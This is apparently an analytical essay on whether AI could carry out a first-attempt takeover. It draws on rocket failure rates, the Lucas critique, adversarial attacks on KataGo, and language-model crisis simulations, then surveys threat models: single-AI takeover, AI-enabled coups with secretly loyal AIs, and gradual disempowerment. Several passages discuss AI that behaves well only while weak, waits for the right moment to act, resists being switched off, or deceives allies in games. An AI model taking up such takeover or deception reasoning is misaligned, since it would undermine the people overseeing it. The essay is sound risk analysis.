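Little Boy, Apollo 11 and Curiosity are famous partly because they worked, so we can't use them to estimate how often first attempts succeed. Rockets are better evidence because people record nearly every launch.

*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) counts the first two flights of new American rockets launched since 1980. It includes heavily modified versions of older rockets but leaves out rockets from inexperienced developers. Seradata's *Analysis and Data*, which covers launches up to about 2013, lists entirely new rockets separately, and The Aerospace Corporation has figures for small rockets.

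| Rockets | Flights counted | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| New or heavily modified, experienced developers, 1980–2017 (Cross and Vesely) | First and second | 15 of 151 (10%) |
| Entirely new, since 1990 (Seradata) | First | 50% |
| Entirely new, since 2000 (Seradata) | First | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Small rockets (The Aerospace Corporation) | First | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Ten flights are too few for a precise estimate, since three failures in ten are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Blue Origin's New Glenn flew almost flawlessly on its first launch in January 2025 but failed to land its booster, according to Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025).

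The gap between the first row and the others suggests that familiar parts and experienced builders help a lot. Cross and Vesely estimated how much familiar parts would help a hypothetical two-stage rocket. They used the past failures of each kind of part to calculate a 13.4% chance that its first flight would fail. The chance fell to about 9% when they assumed that its solid motors, its upper-stage engines and most of its steering equipment had already flown successfully on other rockets. Most of the risk therefore remained in the parts that were still new, such as the software and the stage-separation system.

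They also found that standard risk calculations had badly underestimated early failures, because those calculations describe a mature rocket whose builders have already found and fixed the worst faults. A first flight can be about ten times as likely to fail. A planner who adds up the known risks of each step could make the same mistake.

### What the engineers had to predict

These projects support step 3 better than the fire officers and conquistadors did. In each success, somebody worked out beforehand what an untried action would do, and skill at improvising couldn't have replaced that prediction. Apollo 11 relied on such predictions least, because earlier flights had already tried most of what it had to do.

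Component tests reduced how much engineers had to predict, and safety margins reduced how accurate their predictions had to be. A prediction that may be off by a factor of three is good enough if the design can tolerate a factor of four. Success on the first attempt seems most likely when engineers know the laws involved, have measured the parts under realistic conditions, and have left room for the remaining errors. They need explicit prediction mainly for how the parts will behave together at full scale once nobody can stop or reverse the attempt, which is where the Schiaparelli Mars lander failed.

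An AI that is good at physics could presumably make predictions like these. It is less clear whether an AI planning a takeover could predict the limits of how people will behave, since it has no equation for human behavior like the one for burning air.

### One attempt at alignment

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes to argue that people will probably fail at their first attempt to align a superintelligent AI (make it want what they intend). People couldn't correct an AI powerful enough to stop them, just as engineers can't reach a probe to repair it after launch.

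*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) develops the comparison with two Mars missions. Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, could receive new software by radio. In 1982, an update meant to help its battery overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, so NASA couldn't send a correction and never regained contact. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause is that fuel vapors leaked past a valve and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that tests on Earth couldn't fully reproduce.

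Other researchers, including Paul Christiano, have stressed how much people can learn from experiments on AIs too weak to do serious harm. Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn something this way but doubts that it will be enough. An AI that knows it can't win has a reason to behave well, so it may not behave well once it is stronger, just as someone who repays a ten-dollar loan may not be safe to trust with a billion. One commenter on the essay objects that the question then becomes how much of what people learn from weak AIs applies to strong ones, and that historical analogies can't answer it.

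That objection seems right to me. Many space probe missions worked on the first attempt, including Viking 1's landing. Yudkowsky's better argument is that NASA understood its probes far more thoroughly than anyone understands what happens inside an AI. Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, suggests that people might avoid some situations where the first attempt has to succeed by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over.

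### One attempt at takeover

The same argument applies to an AI takeover, which would also be new as a whole and might not allow a second attempt. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that both sides in a war get only one attempt, yet one of them often wins. In Yudkowsky's example, France relied on its Maginot Line of forts in 1940, and Germany's untried plan for getting around it succeeded.

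The difficulty of first attempts isn't enough to show that humans will lose, because the AI's takeover would also be a first attempt. If humans' first attempt at alignment has a 50% chance of failing, and the resulting AI's first attempt at takeover also has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of a successful takeover on that attempt is 25%. Anyone who cites Mars Observer as evidence that careful experts with excellent physics can still be surprised has to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't be surprised too.

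People, however, have to survive every attempt the AIs make, so repeated attempts would favor the AIs unless people noticed the early failures and learned from them.

An AI may also be able to choose when to act. Yudkowsky says good engineers succeed at unforgiving projects largely because they attempt only what they understand well enough to do. An AI with the same judgment would wait until its plan relied on few uncertain predictions and had a wide margin for error. If its judgment were worse, it might act too soon and warn people, though even a failed attempt could do great harm.

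## Whether human opposition makes every takeover attempt new

Even if an AI has practiced every step of a takeover and waited for a good moment to begin, it would face *adaptive opposition*, meaning people or institutions that change what they do in response to the plan. A skeptic can argue that this opposition makes the attempt new even if all the steps are familiar.

This is probably the skeptic's strongest remaining argument. If it is right, the rules of cause and effect change during a takeover, and AI's successes in mathematics are the weakest evidence about how it would handle that kind of novelty. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't help here either, since it assumes the rules never change.

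### When a reliable pattern breaks

A bank's records may show that about 1% of depositors withdraw money on a given day. The figure can hold for decades, but only because depositors believe the bank is sound. If they start to doubt it, most of them may come to withdraw their money on the same morning, which no amount of data from ordinary days would have shown.

Economist Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* turned this problem into a general criticism of how governments used economic models. One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs $100, capital costs 14% a year, and the machine loses 15% of its value in a year. A company that buys the machine and sells it a year later pays $114, counting the cost of capital, and gets $85 back, so a year's use costs $29.

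A permanent 10% credit lowers the price to $90. It also lowers the resale price by 10%, to $76.50, because anyone who wants a used machine could get the credit on a new one. If the credit lasts only one year, the resale price stays at $85.

| Credit | Cost of a year's use | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $114.00 − $85.00 = $29.00 | |
| Permanent | $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10 | $2.90 |
| This year only | $102.60 − $85.00 = $17.60 | $11.40 |

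An economist who had measured how companies respond to permanent credits would predict the same response to the temporary one. If companies buy machines in proportion to the saving, the real response would be about four times as large. For a credit that repeatedly lasts one year and then disappears for about five, Lucas calculated that it would be about 4.5 times as large, because companies also hold back in the years without the credit. Even if the economist's measurements were accurate, the prediction would be wrong because companies' past behavior depended on what they expected the government to do next.

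Sometimes a pattern breaks because somebody tries to exploit it. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. In Lucas's account, this happens because sellers mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods, and produce more. If a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, sellers come to expect it and stop producing the extra goods.

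An agent that has learned how people act in ordinary times is in the same position as the economist. It may know that officials usually approve a certain kind of request without knowing which of their beliefs the approval depends on. This knowledge has the same weakness as a stored value, which doesn't show how it was calculated.

Secrecy makes people's responses even harder to predict. Lucas concluded that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when both sides understand it the same way. A government that wants to forecast its citizens' response therefore has to explain the policy to them, which a conspirator can't do.

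Lucas's criticism applies to agents that learn patterns of behavior without the reasons behind them. He didn't argue that people are unpredictable. An economist who knew what companies wanted and expected could have worked out the response to the temporary credit from the table. Lucas also thought that people usually adjust slowly, which is why models that ignored the problem often made good short-term forecasts.

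### How a poor player beat a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The first version of the opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, but only when KataGo used little or no search. After the researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule, they trained the opponent further and it learned a better one.

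In the new attack, the opponent builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger, though a beginner can learn to see it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo still predicts with high confidence that it will win "even many moves after it has irreversibly lost." The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to human amateurs.

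KataGo looked ahead correctly but lost because it misjudged the value of the positions it reached in its search. It had a perfect model of the rules, and the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and its search treated the opponent as someone who would play as it would. Simulation is therefore not enough for an agent that faces opponents, because it also needs sound judgment about the strange positions they may lead it into.

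In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training fresh attackers against each. The defenses were training KataGo on examples of the attack, which its developer had already begun to do; alternating attack and defense for nine rounds; and building a new program with a different kind of neural network.

| Defense | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
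|---|---|---|
| Training on examples (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make the program harder to beat. Training on examples protected KataGo completely against the original attacker, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any *fixed* attack took little compute. One of the attackers they trained against the program from the nine rounds won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. However, the program often had to learn from scratch how to handle a slightly different ring of stones, which a person would handle in the same way.

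The weakness may still exist. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be very bad at the game, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report on the livestream, mentions no formal match that would confirm this.

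In a formal match in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game he chose an opening that quickly filled much of the board, to leave the program less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He protected his lead by keeping the game simple rather than steering the program into strange positions. People resisting an AI takeover would also start with a lead, though nobody knows how large it would be.

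The attacks on Go programs seem to support the skeptic, since they show a very capable system failing against an opponent unlike those it had learned from. But the attacker won because it could practice against a target that didn't change. In a takeover, either side could be that target. People can run copies of an AI to look for its weaknesses before they rely on it. An AI can't copy a society, but an institution that follows the same published rules every day is a fairly good substitute for a frozen copy.

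### The poison pill

In 1982 the lawyer Martin Lipton devised the *poison pill* to counter hostile bidders, who routinely bypassed the board and made their offers directly to shareholders. In the form that later became common, the pill lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at half price once the bidder's stake passes a limit, such as 20%.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and a bidder owns 20. The other shareholders can buy one new share for $5 for each of the 80 they hold. If they buy all 80, the company has 180 shares and $400 more in cash, so it is worth $1,400, or about $7.78 a share. The bidder's stake falls from 20% of the company to 11%, and from $200 to about $156. Bidders therefore almost never cross the limit without the board's consent.

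Records of earlier bids contained no poison pill, so an agent that had learned bidding from them would have been unprepared for it. But a good lawyer might have foreseen it, because it relied on boards' existing power to issue new rights to shareholders. Defenders also combine familiar parts, and an agent that understood company law could in principle search for such combinations as well as Lipton could. It would still have to know which of many possible defenses they would choose, or have a plan that would work against most of them.

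Bidders responded by asking shareholders to elect new directors who would cancel the pill. To counter this, many companies let shareholders replace only a third of the board each year. A bidder planning in 1981 would have had to foresee several rounds of these countermeasures.

### Opponents with habits of their own

The same history supports the critics' first reply, that defenders are slow. Inco bid for ESB eight years before Lipton invented the poison pill, and Delaware's supreme court didn't uphold the pill until 1985. In the meantime, many bidders won with the old routine. Defenders had time to invent a counter because each bid threatened only one company and the rest could learn from it. If an AI's first serious attempt succeeded, nobody would be left to learn from it.

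Opponents are also divided, like officers during a coup who each wait to see what the others will do. Surprise can leave opponents little time to adapt. Errors in predicting people's responses accumulate with each round, so an agent that is mediocre at such predictions has a strong reason to prefer short plans.

However, some responses are quick and don't require inventing anything new. Congress declared war the day after Pearl Harbor. People could also shut down machines or refuse orders without knowing exactly what they were facing. If they have AI tools of their own, as Barak and Edelman expect, they may also find cleverer countermeasures much faster than corporate lawyers did.

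Critics also reply that language models are trained on many accounts of how people react when they feel threatened or betrayed. This answers Lucas better than more behavioral data would, because diaries, trial records and novels often give people's reasons. A model trained on accounts of many bank runs can connect withdrawals with trust. But no text records how people behaved once they knew that an AI was trying to take power, since that hasn't happened. The training text includes what people say they would do, which is a weaker guide.

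An agent might also manage without predicting its opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random with equal probability will break even on average against anyone, but will gain nothing from a bad opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent for two small poker games that learned to exploit several kinds of flawed opponent while staying competitive against nearly perfect ones.

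This kind of protection is hard to achieve in larger games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter, including ones designed to produce agents without weaknesses. Those agents were mostly harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still learned to win more than half its fights against agents from every method. The protection also covers only moves that the rules allow, not new ones that an opponent might invent.

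### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how well language models predict an opponent who is also trying to predict them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as opposing leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

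Payne placed the options on a scale that goes up to 1,000 but didn't show it to the models. In the nine games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models' descriptions of each other were fairly accurate and included GPT-5.2's tendency to hold back.

In the other 12 games, the models knew which turn the game would end on, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently. The results below exclude games that models played against themselves.

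| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini cited this when it predicted a conventional mobilization for the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a wave of nuclear strikes. (The simulation sometimes escalates an action by accident, and it turned these strikes into a full nuclear war that GPT-5.2 hadn't chosen.) In another game, Claude was close to winning on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness. Claude noted that desperation might end this restraint, but predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won.

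This is Lucas's problem on a small scale. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint while it still had time to recover, and its opponents treated that restraint as a fixed trait. They knew about the deadline and even mentioned the danger, but they didn't adjust their forecasts enough.

The games also contain evidence for the critics. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but it went further than announced in 60% to 70% of its more aggressive actions. Its opponents could see this in their records and still didn't adjust. So an agent may be able to rely on a pattern in its opponents' behavior for a long time, because they are slow to notice patterns in its own.

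With only 21 games, the win rates are rough estimates. The games with different deadlines also had different stories about what was at stake, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. The three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may predict opponents better.

### How far simulated opponents resemble people

In 329 turns, no model chose one of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25% of the time. Real leaders sometimes give way, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. An AI that had learned about people from these games would expect them to be far more stubborn than they are. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security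 experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Other games between language models have the same limitation. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) studied nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games where each player can cooperate or betray the other. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, which was disastrous for them, while Google's took advantage of cooperative opponents. The media company Every had language models play Diplomacy against each other in 2025, and OpenAI's o3 did best, partly by deceiving its allies. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that warm behavior tended to help. These results show that models can deal with opponents who respond to them, but not how real people would respond. A model may also find another model unusually easy to predict because both learned from much the same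 text.

Cicero's success at Diplomacy is more relevant in this respect, because its opponents were human. But they could only move pieces according to the game's rules, and they didn't know they were playing against a machine. In a takeover, people would probably find out at some point that they were facing an AI, and that discovery might change their behavior more than anything the AI did.

### An experiment with people who can invent

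Researchers could test the skeptic's argument with groups of people who play a game for real money. An AI would first trade and form alliances with them for many rounds while its interests matched theirs. The researchers would then give it a goal that conflicts with everyone else's and tell the players so. Before its first move under the new goal, the AI would have to predict what the players would do. Its predictions should beat both the simple guess that they will carry on as before and the simple guess that they will all unite against it.

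Some groups would choose from a fixed list of actions. Others could write new rules between rounds by majority vote, as boards did when they adopted poison pills. If the AI predicted the first kind of group well but not the second, human inventiveness would be the obstacle. If it predicted both well, the skeptic would lose the best argument that a takeover is new in the relevant sense.

The researchers should also record how many rounds people need to find an effective counter, and how often the AI has already won by then. An AI could predict people badly and still beat them if it needed three rounds to win and they usually took ten to find a counter. To see whether the results apply outside the laboratory, the researchers could ask the AI to forecast how companies and voters will respond to new laws, and compare its accuracy for laws that governments announced long in advance with its accuracy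 for laws that came as a surprise. Lucas's argument implies that responses to the surprise laws should be much harder to forecast.

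## Which routes to catastrophe remain if the skeptic is right

Suppose the skeptic is right that AI can't reliably predict the results of untried actions, that human opposition keeps creating situations that call for such predictions, and that an AI that tried to take over would therefore fail. Some of the catastrophes people fear would still be possible, because they don't depend on an AI's foresight. In some threat models people make the plan and use AI to carry it out, and in others nobody plans the outcome.

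### When the AI has to do the planning

The skeptic's argument applies most strongly to a sudden takeover by a single AI. The AI would need a plan that nobody has carried out, would have to predict how people would fight back, and might get only one attempt.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets three conditions for the kind of AI that worries him, but he doesn't assume that a single AI ends up in charge.

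- *Advanced capability.* It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

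An AI could meet the first condition through research or hacking alone. The planning requirement is also fairly weak. Carlsmith asks only that a system act enough like a planner for people to predict its behavior by treating it as one, and he says MuZero qualifies.

The skeptic's argument matters most for strategic awareness. Carlsmith's test is whether the AI could predict, about as well as humans can, what would happen if it tried to stop them from turning it off. This means predicting the result of an untried action against opponents, so an AI without foresight would fail if people could do it well. If the world is too complicated for anyone to do it well, such an AI could pass, because it would only have to match people's poor guesses.

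In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build such systems affordably by 2070, and about a 5% chance that the whole chain of events would end in catastrophe by then. Someone who lowered the 65% to 10% and kept his other numbers would get less than a 1% chance of catastrophe. But the skeptic's argument is about current AI, so it doesn't justify 10% for 2070. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

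In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By his estimate, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies would be equal in number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more. He also doubts that a balance of power between companies would protect people, because AIs at different companies might cooperate.

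A force that large might not need a new strategy, but Karnofsky assumes that its members can plan like humans. If people can foresee the results of new actions and AIs can't, adding copies won't help much, because every copy lacks the same ability. If nobody can foresee them, the AIs are at no disadvantage, and numbers could decide the outcome. So his case holds if the world is too complicated for anyone to predict, but not if LeCun is right that AI lacks an ability people have.

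### When people do the planning

Carlsmith doesn't count a system that merely writes a plan when asked, because the system isn't using the plan to pursue anything, though the person who asked for it may be.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. In a summary for their research group, Forethought, they list three dangers: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, AIs could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

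A coup carried out by a loyal AI workforce would need the least foresight. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, and those people can refuse. If a coup is a coordination game, as Singh argues, replacing officers with AIs that always obey would remove much of the uncertainty. The plotters would have fewer people to predict, and the AIs would only have to follow orders.

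Davidson and colleagues assume more than the skeptic allows, since they focus on AI that surpasses top human experts in areas including strategic planning. Exclusive access to AI would be worth less without that ability, but people have long planned successful coups without AI.

The human and AI routes can also combine. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup would make it very easy for AIs with goals of their own to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AIs and couldn't easily use people to control them. Such an AI would need little foresight, since people would already have planned the coup and carried out most of it.

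Cyberattacks provide recent evidence of how much AI can add to familiar methods. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel". AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. If an attack costs almost nothing to attempt, attackers can try it on 10,000 organizations, and even a success rate of one in 500 produces about 20 victims.

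So people can do more harm with AI even if it never invents anything. But a rise in ordinary break-ins is far from a catastrophe, and the finding covers only the attacks the agency had seen. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that a week later, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test.

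### When nobody does the planning

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how people could lose control without anyone intending it. He starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It can't use this method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement would show whether it had succeeded.

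Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Companies would get better at raising profits and police forces at reducing complaints, increasingly by manipulating people and hiding failures. People would improve the measures for a while, but eventually the whole system would become too complicated for them to fix. Each AI would only have to learn, through small trials, what raised its own score, and could do so without foreseeing where society was heading.

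*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, puts more weight on people's bargaining power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this need shrinks as AI takes over the work. Suppose a bank automates its loan decisions because its rivals have done so. It loses the employees who could have checked the decisions, and the regulator automates its inspections to keep up. Each step is ordinary, but eventually hardly anyone can explain why the bank refused a loan or get it to change its rules.

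If AI lacks foresight, companies and governments would still need people to judge new situations, and those people would keep some power. But there might be few of them. Most workers could lose their bargaining power while this small group kept its own, which would make it easier for the group to stage a coup.

Christiano also describes a sudden catastrophe. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. During a war or some other shock, enough of them might turn against people or break down that society couldn't recover. To wait for the right moment, systems must understand their situation, and the skeptic doubts that they do. Even without that understanding, automated systems could fail together if a shock put them all in conditions they weren't trained for. This is more likely if the skeptic's step 2 is right, since it implies that learned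 habits fail in unfamiliar situations.

### What each route requires

The table gives rough judgments of how much each threat model depends on the abilities that the skeptic thinks AI lacks.

| Threat model | Who supplies the foresight | Needs a novel plan | Needs predictions of opponents | Has to work the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by one AI | The AI | Yes | Yes | Probably |
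| Takeover by many human-level AIs | The AIs | Not necessarily | Yes, about as good as people's | Probably |
| Coup by people using AI | People | Not necessarily | Yes, but people can make them | Usually |
| Mass cyberattacks by people using AI | People | No | Few | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody | No | No | No |
| Many automated systems failing together | Nobody | No | No | No |

A catastrophe that needs no foresight may still be unlikely. Mass cyberattacks are the only item in the table that is already happening, and they are the least likely to end with humans permanently losing control.

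### Whether people would have time to correct the problem

The skeptic can answer that the remaining threats are slower, or at least leave people time to respond. Carlsmith makes a similar point about AI systems that don't seek power. He argues that they can do only as much harm as their existing power allows and won't try to keep that power when people intervene, so he finds it hard to see why people would fail to correct the problem in time.

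People have corrected slow, unplanned harms before. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the layer has begun to recover.

Coups are a clear exception because they can be over within a day, so the correction has to come beforehand. Davidson and colleagues recommend, for example, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

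The skeptic's answer works better for cyberattacks. The NCSC said that current tools are easy to detect and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But recognizing the trend took time. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise with the number of newly discovered weaknesses. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September.

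Defenders may also be too busy to use the time they have. An NCSC official warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Some security companies are turning clients away because they lack capacity (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*), though not all companies agree there is a shortage.

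Gradual disempowerment might leave plenty of time but no obvious moment to act. Christiano thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may also never see the medium-sized ones that would have alarmed everybody. And a country that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals.

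Carlsmith's limit on harm also rises as people give AI more power. Suppose AI's share of the work in an essential service doubles every year. If people become alarmed when it reaches 20% and take two years to agree on a limit, AI will be doing 80% by then, and many of the people who knew how to do the work will have left. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that after enough delegation, people would have no other options, and the AIs could stop them from reversing it. The lack of other options would be a problem even if the AIs never resisted.

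Some evidence suggests that relying on AI makes people worse at correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumors without AI after several months of using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These effects fall far short of a society losing control. The report calls it "highly speculative" that they could add up to wider social harm, but also says that researchers lack methods for detecting this. People could therefore miss the period when AI was still easy to correct.

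*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the slow scenarios all assume AI keeps progressing while people lose power. If weakening institutions also disrupted the companies that build AI, the process might stall and give people another chance to regain control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports the skeptic on takeover by AI itself. In February 2026 it judged that AI systems weren't yet capable of escaping human control, though they were improving. It didn't attribute this specifically to a lack of foresight, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The report also warns of an "evidence dilemma" in which policies based on limited evidence may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for better evidence could leave society vulnerable.

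Developers who are trying to give AI the foresight it lacks, including LeCun's company, would also have more time to succeed. If they succeed after people have handed AI much of the economy and the armed forces, an AI that tried to take control would need far fewer unprecedented steps.
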